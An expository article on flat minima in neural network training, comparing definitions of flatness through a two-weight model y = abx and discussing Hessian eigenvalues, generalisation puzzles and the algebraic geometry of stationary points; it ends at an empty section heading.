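# Flat minima in deep learning: what they are, how they connect, and whether they predict generalisation

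## Training loss, minima and the generalisation gap

A flat minimum is a setting of a neural network's weights at which the error on the training examples is low and stays low when the weights change slightly. At a sharp minimum the error is equally low but rises steeply when the weights change. Many researchers hold that networks at flat minima perform better on data they were not trained on. If so, researchers should be able to judge a network, and perhaps improve it, from the shape of its training error alone. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to David Wolpert's 1993 work and describes it as still disputed. It reports that some studies found little correlation between flatness and performance, and that in some cases sharper minima did better.

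### How a network trains

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and a list of weights w, it computes an output f(x; w), such as a score for each possible label. The network that won the main image-recognition contest of 2012 had about 60 million weights and took a few days to train on a few million labelled images (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016, *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*).

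Training starts from n examples, each an input xᵢ paired with its right answer yᵢ. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake. It may be the squared difference between output and answer, or the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right label. The training loss, or empirical loss, is the average over the examples:

L(w) = (ℓ(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)) / n

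The examples stay fixed during training, so L depends only on the weights. With two weights, L can be drawn as a surface over a plane, where the height at each point is the loss. A network with millions of weights has the same kind of surface in more dimensions.

The gradient ∇L is the list of slopes of this surface, one partial derivative for each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent takes repeated small steps the opposite way:

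w ← w − η ∇L(w)

The number η is the learning rate. The parameters stop moving at stationary points, where the gradient is zero. A stationary point can be a minimum, a maximum, or a saddle, from which the loss surface rises in some directions and falls in others.

Computing the full gradient requires going through every training example before each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead draws a random batch of examples and uses their average gradient to take a step. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal explain the saving with a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller set. Each full gradient then takes ten times as much computation as it would on the smaller set and adds no information, while each SGD step takes the same amount on both.

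SGD has two settings, the learning rate and the batch size. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule of thumb that doubling both and halving the number of steps keeps the path of the weights nearly the same. Other changes to the settings alter where the path ends, which changes how well the network performs on new data.

### Why an exact fit is a puzzle

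The aim of training is a low test loss, which is the average loss on new examples from the same source as the training data. Practitioners estimate it on a test set that they keep out of training. The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the average loss on the training data.

Classical learning theory bounds the generalisation gap by limiting what a model can express. The best-known measure of this is the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that the model can label in every possible yes-or-no pattern, given suitable weights. With n independent examples, the gap is at most of the order of √((d/n) log(n/d)), ignoring a small term for the confidence level. This bound is useful when d is much smaller than n. For neural networks, d tends to grow with the number of weights, but that number is only a rough guide. For example, the family sin(αx) has one adjustable number and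 an infinite VC dimension, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) note in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*.

Many networks are overparametrised, which means they have more weights than they need to fit the training data exactly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, once with the true training labels and once with random ones. A version of the Inception network with 1,649,402 weights, more than 27 for each picture in the collection, reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures both times. On test pictures it scored 85.75% after learning the true labels and 9.78%, which is chance level for ten classes, after learning the random ones. These runs used neither random cropping of the pictures nor weight decay, a penalty on large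 weights. Using both raised the test score with true labels only to 89.05%.

The gap between training and test accuracy grew from about 14 percentage points in the first run to 90 in the second, though the network, its size and the training procedure were the same. Those factors alone therefore cannot explain the difference. A network that can memorise random labels for its whole training set also has far too much capacity for the classical guarantee to be informative.

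Zhang and colleagues also randomised only a share of the labels. The networks again fitted all the training data, and their test error grew steadily with that share. A network trained this way fits every example that kept its true label, yet it does worse on new pictures than a network trained only on true labels. The same architecture can therefore fit the same correct examples exactly and generalise either well or badly, depending on its weights.

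An interpolating solution is a setting of the weights that fits every training example exactly. Two such solutions can make very different predictions on other inputs. For example, suppose a straight line ux + v is fitted to a single training example, x = 1 with answer 1. Any u and v that add up to 1 fit it exactly. At x = 2, the line with u = 1 and v = 0 predicts 2, while the line with u = −9 and v = 10 predicts −8. Both have zero training loss, so the training loss can't be used to choose between them.

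Among the solutions that fit the training data, training somehow usually finds one that generalises well. This can take a long time. In grokking, which *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) analyses, a network reaches almost zero training error but performs badly on new data for many further steps, then improves sharply while its training error hardly changes. Good solutions are not necessarily the most common ones. *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) proves, for particular statistical models, that all but an exponentially small fraction of the exact fits perform at nearly the same level. This result is at odds with an earlier claim that good classifiers are abundant among exact fits, which holds only when the classes are very far apart.

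The difficulty is greater with noisy data, where some labels are wrong or ambiguous and even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of new cases. A network that fits the training set exactly has zero training error, so its gap equals its test error, which is at least q. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, no amount of data can bring the gap below q, so a theory that works by showing that the gap shrinks cannot explain why such a network does well. Yet exact fits to noisy data often do well. In several families of models, as capacity grows, test error first falls, then rises until the model can just fit the training set, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

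Some researchers think the mystery is overblown. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces much of the puzzling behaviour with ordinary linear models. A polynomial of order 150, with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, fits simple data sensibly and can also fit pure noise perfectly. Wilson recommends a flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions, and older theorems give guarantees for that combination. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to appeals to simplicity because how simple an individual model is depends on the language used to describe it. The theorems do not remove this difficulty. They hold for any ranking of solutions fixed before seeing the data, but they give strong guarantees only if the ranking happens to favour the solution that training finds. Which ranking suits real data is still an open question.

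Implicit bias is the usual name for a preference that comes from the training algorithm itself. According to Matveev and colleagues, the two most discussed candidates are a bias towards weights of small overall size and a bias towards flat minima.

Large language models fit this picture less well. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives about one weight for every 20 training tokens (words or pieces of words) as the best use of a computing budget. Such a model is not overparametrised relative to its tokens, but it has hundreds of times more weights than training documents, which are closer to being independent examples. The measured generalisation gap is very small. The puzzle in its pure form, zero training error with good test performance, arises mainly in networks that train on a limited data set many times over.

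### Curvature in a model with two weights

The gradient is zero at every stationary point, so distinguishing a flat one from a sharp one requires second derivatives. For a function of one weight, a small step t away from a minimum raises the loss by about ½L″t². For several weights, the Hessian is the square matrix of second derivatives, with one entry for each pair of weights. Its eigenvectors are the directions that multiplication by the matrix only stretches or flips, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector, so a small step of length t in that direction from a stationary point changes the loss by about ½λt².

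The model y = abx is small enough to show all of this by hand. It is a network with one input, a hidden unit that multiplies by a, and an output unit that multiplies by b. Give it a single training example, x = 1 with answer y = 1, and squared error. The training loss is

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)²

and its two slopes are

∂L/∂a = 2b(ab − 1)

∂L/∂b = 2a(ab − 1)

The stationary points, where both first derivatives are zero, are the hyperbola ab = 1, where the loss is 0, and the origin, where it is 1. The second derivative is 2b² with respect to a and 2a² with respect to b, and the mixed derivative is 4ab − 2.

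At the origin the first two vanish and the mixed derivative is −2, which makes the eigenvalues 2 and −2. The loss rises along the line a = −b and falls along the line a = b, so the origin is a saddle. On the hyperbola the mixed derivative is 2, and the Hessian is

```
| 2b²    2  |
|  2    2a² |
```

The eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, here 2(a² + b²), and multiply to its determinant, here 4a²b² − 4. Since ab = 1, the determinant is zero, so one eigenvalue is 0 and the other is 2(a² + b²). The loss does not change along the hyperbola, so the eigenvector for 0 is its tangent direction, (a, −b). The eigenvector for 2(a² + b²) is (b, a), which is perpendicular to the hyperbola.

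| Weights (a, b) | Larger eigenvalue | Loss after a step of 0.1 across the curve | Upper limit on the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0.021 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0.5) | 8.5 | 0.043 | 0.235 |
| (10, 0.1) | 200.02 | 1.000 | 0.01 |

At (10, 0.1), a step of 0.1 can raise the loss to 1, which is no better than at the origin, where the model outputs zero for every input. The larger Hessian eigenvalue grows without limit further out along the curve. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) shows that the same happens for any smooth loss l(ab) with a curved minimum, because the minima lie on a hyperbola where the larger eigenvalue is l″ · (a² + b²).

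The last column of the table comes from a simple calculation. Near a minimum, one step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, that factor is below −1, and each step overshoots by more than the last. With η = 0.1, the limit on λ is 20. One step from (1, 1.1) changes ab from 1.1 to about 1.06, while one step from (10, 0.11) changes it from 1.1 to about −0.9. The learning rate therefore rules out some minima. Simon and colleagues report that when real networks train on the full gradient, the largest eigenvalue climbs until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, a regime researchers call the edge of stability. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reproduces this behaviour in linear networks with one neuron per layer, which include y = abx.

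In this example, the larger Hessian eigenvalue at a minimum is exactly 2(a² + b²), so the flattest minima, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), also have the smallest weights. This link between flatness and small weights does not carry over to larger networks. Matveev and colleagues found that in trained networks, once the learning rate passes a critical value, raising it further gives flatter solutions with larger weights.

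Its mixture of one zero and one large eigenvalue, however, is typical. Sagun and colleagues (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, found that after training most eigenvalues cluster around zero and a few are large and positive. When they enlarged the network, the large eigenvalues did not change and the cluster at zero tightened. They took this as a sign of overparametrisation. But overparametrisation cannot be the whole cause, because Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, finds that the cluster persists when training examples far outnumber weights, and attributes it to symmetries that the trained network almost has.

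The largest models may not be at a minimum. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the Hessian's eigenvalues for an OpenAI language model with 120 billion weights, using a standard collection of text, and some are very large and negative. The loss on that text could therefore still fall steeply in some directions, so the model had not memorised it. This is a rough estimate from ten iterations of the method, and the text may not have been in the training data.

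On the hyperbola, the larger eigenvalue at (10, 0.1) is fifty times the one at (1, 1), although both points compute the same function, y = x, and so have the same loss on any new data. For the straight line ux + v, the loss on the one example is (u + v − 1)², whose Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 4 everywhere. All its exact fits are therefore equally flat, but their predictions at x = 2 can take any value. These examples raise the questions of how to define flatness, given that its plainest measure can change while the function stays the same, and whether, under any definition, the flatness of the point where training ends helps predict the loss on new data.

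## Competing definitions of a flat minimum

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of flatness. The definitions in use give different results even for the two-weight model y = abx with loss L(a, b) = (ab − 1)², whose minima form the hyperbola ab = 1. Under most definitions, the minimum at (1, 1) is much flatter than the one at (10, 0.1), but under some the two are equally flat.

### A large region of nearly constant error

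The term comes from *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), which sets a tolerable training error and calls any weights with error below it an acceptable minimum. It defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of acceptable minima, rather than a single point, in which the network computes almost the same function throughout. In the two-weight model, a narrow strip around the hyperbola is such a region because y = abx hardly changes within it, so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) lie in the same flat minimum.

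A whole region is hard to search for, so their training algorithm looks for boxes inside it. The box has the current weights at its centre and its edges parallel to the weight axes. It is as large as possible, provided that no shift inside it changes the outputs by more than a small amount δ (the sum of squared changes). A second condition requires every weight to contribute equally to the change. For a network with n weights, one output and one training example, the half-length of the box along weight wᵢ is, to first order,

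Δwᵢ = √δ / (n · |∂f/∂wᵢ|)

In the two-weight model, the output changes at rate b with respect to a, and at rate a with respect to b. The box therefore has half-lengths of √δ/(2|b|) along a and √δ/(2|a|) along b. Its area is δ/|ab|, which equals δ everywhere on the hyperbola, so all the minima are equally flat by this measure. With δ = 0.01, the box at (1, 1) is a square with half-lengths of 0.05, while the box at (10, 0.1) has half-lengths of 0.5 and 0.005. Both have an area of 0.01.

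Boxes with edges along the axes fit diagonal valleys poorly. When the straight line ux + v is fitted to the single example x = 1, y = 1, the loss is zero all along u + v = 1, yet the box is a small square at every point. If a weight affects no training output, its derivative is zero and the box becomes infinitely long. The definition requires similar outputs on all possible inputs, but the algorithm checks only the training inputs, so it ignores how much the predictions at x = 2 vary along u + v = 1.

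### The volume of the low-loss region

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) defines the flatness of a minimum w as the volume of the largest connected set of weights that contains w and has loss below L(w) + ε everywhere. This definition drops the requirement that the network compute nearly the same function throughout the region.

For (ab − 1)² with ε = 0.01, the region around (1, 1) is the strip where ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The strip has height 0.2/a at a given a, so its area between a = 1 and a = A is 0.2 · ln A. This grows without limit as A grows, so the total area is infinite, as Josz (2025) points out in *On the geometry of flat minima*.

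ReLU units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Dinh and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer of these units, the connected region of low loss around every minimum has infinite volume, unless all the weights in one of the two layers are zero. Multiplying the first layer by a positive number α and dividing the second by α leaves the network's function unchanged. If the two layers have equally many weights, this rescaling moves a small box of low-loss weights without changing its volume. Repeating it with a large enough α gives infinitely many separate boxes of equal volume, all in the same connected region. If the layers differ in size, rescaling can make the volume of a single box arbitrarily large.

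Even if the volume were finite, it would be the same for any two minima in the same connected set, because they share one low-loss region. Measuring only within a fixed distance of the minimum would remove both problems, but the result would then depend on the distance chosen. Researchers still estimate volumes in practice. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), which is not the paper by Dinh and colleagues, comes with code that measures the volumes of minima for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

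### The worst loss nearby

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, looked for the worst point close to the minimum instead. They let each weight wᵢ move by up to r(|wᵢ| + 1), where r is a small number, and define sharpness as

100 × (highest loss in the box − L(w)) / (1 + L(w))

With r = 0.001, the two-weight model has a sharpness of 0.0016 at (1, 1) and 0.0147 at (10, 0.1), about nine times as much. The largest Hessian eigenvalue differs by a factor of fifty between these points. Sharpness differs less because the box lets small weights move less, and at (10, 0.1) the loss is most sensitive to the small weight b.

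Dinh and colleagues replace the box with a ball of radius r and drop the factor of 100. For small r, the result is close to λr²/(2(1 + L(w))), where λ is the largest Hessian eigenvalue. On the hyperbola, this equals (a² + b²)r².

Finding the highest loss in a box is a hard optimisation problem. Keskar and colleagues ran a standard optimiser for only ten iterations, so their values are lower bounds on the true maximum. To check that a tiny set of directions was not misleading them, they repeated the search in random subspaces of 100 dimensions. For the deeper of their two CIFAR-10 networks, trained with large batches, the average score was 925 in the full space and 25 in the random subspaces. They explain that the loss around large-batch solutions rises steeply in only a small share of the dimensions, for example 5%.

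The score also depends on the radius r. Halving r from 0.001 to 0.0005 reduced the score from 925 to 175, a factor of about five. If second derivatives alone determined the rise in loss, the factor would be four. A score of 925 means that the loss rose by about nine, whereas a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a cross-entropy of only 2.3. The search had therefore gone well beyond the region where the Hessian describes the loss.

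The choice of radius can change which of two minima is flatter. Suppose the loss rises by t² at distance t from one minimum and by t²/2 + 10t⁴ at the same distance from another. At t = 0.1 the rises are 0.01 and 0.006, so the second minimum is flatter. At t = 0.5 they are 0.25 and 0.75, so the first is flatter.

### Curvature: the largest eigenvalue and the trace

Measures based on the Hessian don't require choosing a radius. The two most common are its largest eigenvalue and its trace, the sum of all its eigenvalues. At the minima of (ab − 1)² the smaller eigenvalue is zero, so both measures equal 4 at (1, 1) and 200.02 at (10, 0.1).

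*Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) extends this example to a chain of m weights whose product is the output. The minima again form connected valleys, and each valley has one flattest point, where all the weights have the same magnitude. There are 2ᵐ⁻¹ such points, which for m = 2 are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If gradient descent starts next to a minimum that is too sharp for its learning rate, it moves along the valley until it reaches one that is flat enough.

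In larger networks, the top eigenvalue and the trace can rank minima differently. A minimum with a single eigenvalue of 10 and zeros elsewhere has a larger top eigenvalue than one with a hundred eigenvalues of 1, but its trace is ten times smaller. In *Entropy-SGD*, Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016) computed every eigenvalue for an image network with about 47,000 weights, trained on MNIST. The largest was almost 40, and about 94% were smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude. Those 44,000 or so tiny eigenvalues can add at most 4.4 to the trace, so here the trace mostly reflects the few steep directions. Some eigenvalues were negative, down to −0.46, so the point was not quite a minimum. Negative eigenvalues lower the trace and can make a point look flatter than it is.

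Second derivatives do not always show how flat a minimum is. For the loss (ab − 1)⁴, the Hessian is zero at every minimum, so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are both perfectly flat by either measure, although the loss rises much faster around (10, 0.1). In ReLU networks, the Hessian may not exist at some minima.

Because both measures change along the hyperbola while the function stays the same, researchers have since designed measures that rescaling does not affect.

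### The average loss under random noise

Flatness can also mean that random changes to the weights do little harm on average. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) describes it in these terms for classifiers: random changes to the weights make the boundaries between classes wiggle, and at a flat minimum the training accuracy hardly changes. As a formula, the measure is the average of

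L(w + σξ) − L(w)

where ξ is a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution and σ sets the size of the noise. PAC-Bayes bounds, which are guarantees on the average test loss of randomly perturbed weights, use averages of this kind.

For (ab − 1)² the average can be worked out exactly. At a minimum, the perturbed output differs from 1 by σ(aξ₂ + bξ₁) + σ²ξ₁ξ₂, and the average of its square is

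σ²(a² + b²) + σ⁴

With σ = 0.1, the average rise in loss is 0.020 at (1, 1) and 1.000 at (10, 0.1). For small σ and any smooth loss, the average rise at a minimum is about σ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian. In a network with a million weights, it is therefore about the same whether the Hessian has one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest zero, or a million eigenvalues of 0.0001.

The result also depends on how the noise is spread over the weights. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber average the squared change in the outputs over a box that allows larger shifts in less sensitive weights. In the two-weight model this average is about δ/6 at every minimum. With equal noise on both weights, (10, 0.1) is fifty times sharper than (1, 1), but the two are equally sharp if the less sensitive weight gets proportionally more noise.

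### Local entropy

Local entropy comes from statistical physics, where an entropy is the logarithm of a number of states. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) studied the simplest case, a single-layer network with N weights, each +1 or −1, that has to classify a set of random patterns correctly. The local entropy of a solution W is 1/N times the logarithm of the number of other solutions that differ from W in a fraction d of the weights. If it is positive for all small d, W lies in a dense cluster with exponentially many solutions close by.

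They found that typical solutions are isolated, with no others close by, but that rare dense clusters also exist up to about 0.83 patterns per weight, beyond which the problem has no solutions. Simple training algorithms tend to end up in the dense clusters. In calculations of this kind, the local entropy around a typical solution is negative at small distances. For binary weights, local entropy is the logarithm of a count of solutions and cannot be negative, so *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks* (2023) calls this result unphysical. It indicates that there are no solutions at that distance.

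Local entropy depends on the distance d, so it is a curve rather than a single number. *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (2021) computed these curves for solutions with different margins, meaning how far the output stays from the threshold between the two answers. With 0.5 patterns per weight, a typical solution with a margin below about 0.03 has a small dense neighbourhood and then a gap with no solutions. With a larger margin, the dense region seems to have no characteristic size. Baldassi and colleagues found that above about 0.77 patterns per weight, even the curves for the densest clusters stop rising steadily with distance. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) describes a conjecture that the clusters break into disconnected pieces there and that training becomes hard even for good algorithms.

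Chaudhari and colleagues adapted the idea to ordinary continuous weights by replacing the count with an integral over all weights w′:

F(w, γ) = log ∫ exp(−L(w′) − (γ/2)‖w − w′‖²) dw′

Points w′ with low loss contribute most. The second term in the exponent reduces the contribution of points far from w, and γ, called the scope, sets how strongly. A large γ gives a function that closely follows the original loss, while a very small γ gives almost the same value everywhere. The training method, Entropy-SGD, maximises F. Each update requires the average position of w′ under this weighting, which the method estimates with 5 to 20 steps of noisy gradient descent.

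Apart from a constant, F is the logarithm of the average of exp(−L) under random noise with variance σ² = 1/γ. Averaging exp(−L) instead of L reduces the influence of high-loss points around sharp minima. A point with a loss of 100 adds 100 to the sum when L is averaged, but almost nothing when exp(−L) is averaged. With γ = 100, or σ = 0.1, the second-order approximation gives each minimum on the hyperbola a penalty of ½ log(1 + λ/γ), where λ = 2(a² + b²). The penalty is 0.02 at (1, 1), the same as the average rise in loss under noise, and 0.55 at (10, 0.1), about half the average rise. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that averaging the loss can create an artificial minimum between two nearby sharp valleys, and that local entropy gives more weight to wide valleys.

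F combines depth and width, so a wide valley with a higher training loss can score above a narrow one with a lower loss. The method is designed to favour wide valleys in this way. But you can't tell from a high score alone whether a point is flat or simply low, and multiplying the loss by a constant changes how much depth counts relative to width.

### Flat as the opposite of isolated

In *The Loss Surface Of Deep Linear Networks Viewed Through The Algebraic Geometry Lens*, Mehta, Chen and colleagues (2018) call a stationary point flat if and only if it is not isolated, meaning that it lies on a positive-dimensional component, where the loss is exactly constant. By this definition, all the minima of (ab − 1)² are flat, including (10, 0.1), but the saddle at the origin is not. A point is either flat or not, so multiplying the loss by a million leaves the flat minima unchanged. The minimum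 of t⁴ has zero curvature but is isolated, so it is not flat. They suggest the word "wide" for minima around which the loss is only nearly constant. They also work with complex as well as real solutions of the gradient equations, so the minimum of (s² + t²)² at the origin belongs to a continuous set of complex solutions, although it is the only real one.

### Josz's ordering

Josz's own definition keeps the idea of the worst loss in a ball but removes the choice of radius. Let V(w, r) be the largest change in the loss within distance r of w:

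V(w, r) = max |L(w′) − L(w)| over all w′ with ‖w′ − w‖ ≤ r

A point w is at least as flat as a point v if V(w, r) ≤ V(v, r) for every sufficiently small r. Josz calls a minimum flat if it is at least as flat as all nearby points with the same loss, and globally flat if this holds for all points with the same loss. Equivalently, one minimum is flatter than another if it is farther from the nearest point where the loss has changed by a given small amount. For a wide class of functions, including polynomials and ReLU networks with squared error, any two points can be compared.

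On the hyperbola, V(w, r) is close to (a² + b²)r², so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are the only flat minima. They are also the only flat minima of (ab − 1)⁴, because raising the changes in loss to a higher power preserves their order. The Hessian of (ab − 1)⁴ does not distinguish between the minima.

Josz applies the ordering to two other losses that cause trouble for earlier definitions. The first is a network with one ReLU unit and a constant term, trained on one example:

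L(a, b, c) = (b · ReLU(a) + c − 1)²

At minima with a = 0 and b ≠ 0, the gradient is zero and the Hessian does not exist, but V is still defined. When a is negative, the unit is off and only c affects the output, so V is r². When a is positive, V is about (1 + a² + b²)r², which is larger. The flat minima are therefore those with c = 1 and the unit switched off. Josz also counts the points with a = 0, c = 1 and |b| ≤ 1 as flat, but this is correct only for b = 0. When b ≠ 0, a step of length r that changes a and c together can change the output by about √(1 + b²) · r, so V exceeds r².

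The second example is

L(w₁, w₂) = w₂² + w₁²w₂⁴

Its minima are all the points with w₂ = 0, and the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 2 at each of them, so they are all equally flat by that measure. But V is r² + w₁²r⁴, up to smaller terms, so the origin is the only flat minimum in Josz's sense. The difference in V can be small. At w₁ = 3 and r = 0.1, V is about 0.0109, compared with 0.01 at the origin. It still affects training, since gradient descent with a slowly shrinking learning rate converges to the origin.

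Josz also gives a full description of the flat minima in matrix factorisation, where the loss is

L(X, Y) = ½‖XY − M‖²

Here M is a fixed matrix, X and Y are matrices of weights, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is the loss of a two-layer linear network whose training inputs are the unit vectors. Suppose that X and Y are large enough for an exact fit. Write |X| for the spectral norm of X, the largest factor by which X can stretch a vector. At every exact fit, the largest Hessian eigenvalue is |X|² + |Y|², and a minimum is flat if and only if

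|X| = |Y| = √|M|

Every flat minimum is also globally flat. When the matrices are single numbers and M = 1, the condition becomes |a| = |b| = 1, as on the hyperbola.

Some earlier papers reported that flat minima are balanced, meaning that XᵀX = YYᵀ. Josz shows that balanced minima are always flat but that flat minima need not be balanced. For example, let M be the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. Take X diagonal with entries 2 and t, and Y diagonal with entries 2 and 1/t. Their product is M for every t, and both spectral norms are 2 when t lies between ½ and 2. All these pairs are flat by Josz's definition, but only t = 1 is balanced. The trace of the Hessian varies among them, from 20 at t = 1 to 24.5 at t = 2. So the trace and Josz's ordering disagree about which of these minima are flattest, although all of them compute the same function.

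Gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps XᵀX − YYᵀ constant. In the two-weight model this quantity is a² − b², so a run that starts very near (10, 0.1) ends very near it. Josz instead starts at a minimum and goes downhill on the squared size of XᵀX − YYᵀ. This path keeps the loss at zero, never becomes sharper, and ends at a balanced and therefore flat minimum. After time t the largest eigenvalue is at most 2|M| + 1/t.

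The ordering also has weaknesses. It compares minima by their steepest direction, so a minimum with one steep direction can tie with one that has a thousand equally steep directions. The minima of the loss w₁² + w₂⁴(1 + w₃²) differ in how fast the loss rises along w₂, but Josz shows that they are all flat because the loss rises more along w₁ at small distances. Because the ordering uses a limit of shrinking balls, it also doesn't account for the loss at the distances that training steps cover. If the loss at distance t rises by t² from one minimum and by t²/2 + 10t⁴ from another, the second is flatter in Josz's sense, although its loss is higher from about t = 0.22 onwards. The ordering also doesn't measure how much flatter one minimum is than another.

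The table compares all eight definitions. Its last column concerns two minima on one connected set, such as (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

| Definition | What it measures | Scale | Graded or yes-or-no | Can it rank two minima on one connected set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large region, measured by a box | Size of the box of weights in which the outputs hardly change | Finite, though the algorithm uses first derivatives | Graded | Sometimes; all tie on ab = 1 |
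| Volume of the low-loss region | Volume of the connected region with loss below L(w) + ε | Finite | Graded | No, they share the region |
| Worst loss nearby | Highest loss in a small box or ball | Finite | Graded | Yes |
| Largest eigenvalue or trace | Curvature in the steepest direction, or summed over all directions | Local | Graded | Yes, if the second derivatives differ |
| Average loss under noise | Mean rise in loss after random changes to the weights | Finite | Graded | Yes |
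| Local entropy | Amount of low-loss weights nearby, combined with how low the loss is | Finite | Graded | Yes |
| Not isolated | Whether the point lies on a continuous set of stationary points | Local | Yes-or-no | No, all are flat |
| Josz's ordering | Largest change in loss in shrinking balls | Local | Ordering without a number | Yes |

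## Connected sets of stationary points and isolated singular points

By the definition that Mehta and colleagues use, a stationary point is flat if other stationary points lie arbitrarily close to it. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are not enough to check this. Consider two losses with two weights each:

x² + y⁴ and (xy)²

The Hessian of x² + y⁴ at the origin and the Hessian of (xy)² at (1, 0) both have eigenvalues 2 and 0. Both points are therefore singular, meaning that the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. The origin is isolated because it is the only stationary point of x² + y⁴, but (1, 0) lies on a whole line of minima, y = 0, where (xy)² is zero. A step of 0.1 from each point in the direction of the zero eigenvalue raises x² + y⁴ by 0.0001 and leaves (xy)² unchanged.

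The near-zero eigenvalues that Sagun and colleagues found in trained networks could likewise mean that the weights lie on a continuous set of equally good solutions, or that the loss rises very slowly, as y⁴ does near y = 0.

Two rules do hold. If no eigenvalue is zero, the stationary point is isolated. Close to the point the gradient is almost exactly the Hessian times the displacement, and a Hessian without zero eigenvalues turns every nonzero displacement into a nonzero gradient. In the other direction, suppose that a smooth curve w(t) consists of stationary points. Then ∇L(w(t)) = 0 for every t, and differentiating with respect to t gives

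H(w(t)) · w′(t) = 0

where H is the Hessian. The tangent of the curve is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. On a smooth surface of stationary points there are two independent tangents, and so at least two zero eigenvalues. A continuous set of stationary points always produces zero eigenvalues, but zero eigenvalues do not always come from a continuous set.

### Components, dimension and connectedness

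If the loss is a polynomial in the weights, its partial derivatives are too, so the stationary points are the solutions of a system of polynomial equations. Algebraic geometry studies such systems and has terms for the shapes their solutions form.

An algebraic set is the set of all solutions of a system of polynomial equations. It is irreducible if it is not the union of two smaller algebraic sets. Every algebraic set can be written in exactly one way as a union of finitely many irreducible ones, none containing another, which are called its irreducible components. The dimension of a component is the number of coordinates that can vary independently near a typical point: 0 for a single point, 1 for a curve and 2 for a surface.

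A connected component is a largest piece of a set in which a path inside the set joins any two points. It may contain several irreducible components. For example, the stationary points of (xy)² form two irreducible components, the lines x = 0 and y = 0, but only one connected component because the lines cross. Yang (2021), in *The Landscape of Multi-Layer Linear Neural Network*, computes the stationary points for a chain of four weights whose product is the output. The minima form one three-dimensional irreducible component. The saddles form six planes, one for each pair of weights that can be zero together, and all six meet at the origin.

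The loss is the same everywhere on a connected component. To see why, let a smooth path w(t) run through stationary points only. By the chain rule,

dL(w(t))/dt = ∇L(w(t)) · w′(t) = 0

because the gradient is zero at every point of the path. In an algebraic set, a path of finitely many smooth pieces joins any two points of a connected component, so the loss has the same value at both. The path has to be smooth enough for the chain rule. In 1935 Hassler Whitney constructed a function with continuous first derivatives whose value changes along a connected but very jagged curve of stationary points. Polynomials have no such curves. Yang puts forward the constancy of the loss on each irreducible component of a linear network only as a hypothesis, and tests it by computing the loss at two or more points of each. The chain-rule argument proves it.

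Four small losses cover the main possibilities:

| Loss | Real stationary points | Hessian eigenvalues | Complex stationary points |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y⁴ | The origin | 2 and 0 | The origin |
| (ab − 1)² | Two branches of the hyperbola ab = 1 | 0 and 2(a² + b²) | One connected curve |
| | The origin | 2 and −2 | The origin |
| (xy)² | The lines x = 0 and y = 0 | 0 and a positive number, but 0 and 0 at the crossing | Two crossing lines |
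| (x² + y²)² | The origin | 0 and 0 | Two crossing lines, y = ix and y = −ix |

The stationary points of (ab − 1)² are the minima, which form the curve ab = 1, and a separate saddle at the origin. With real weights the curve has two disconnected pieces, because a path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) would have to pass through a = 0, where ab cannot equal 1. With complex weights the curve is connected, and the path a = e^{iθ}, b = e^{−iθ}, with θ running from 0 to π, joins these two points while keeping ab = 1.

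The losses (xy)² and (x² + y²)² both have a Hessian of zeros at the origin. The first has minima all along the lines x = 0 and y = 0, while the second equals r⁴ at distance r from the origin, so its only minimum is there. Over the complex numbers, the two losses have the same form, because substituting u = x + iy and v = x − iy turns (x² + y²)² into (uv)². Mehta and colleagues count complex solutions because they want a method that removes every continuous set, real or complex, so they call the origin of (x² + y²)² flat.

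### An isolated degenerate saddle in a residual network

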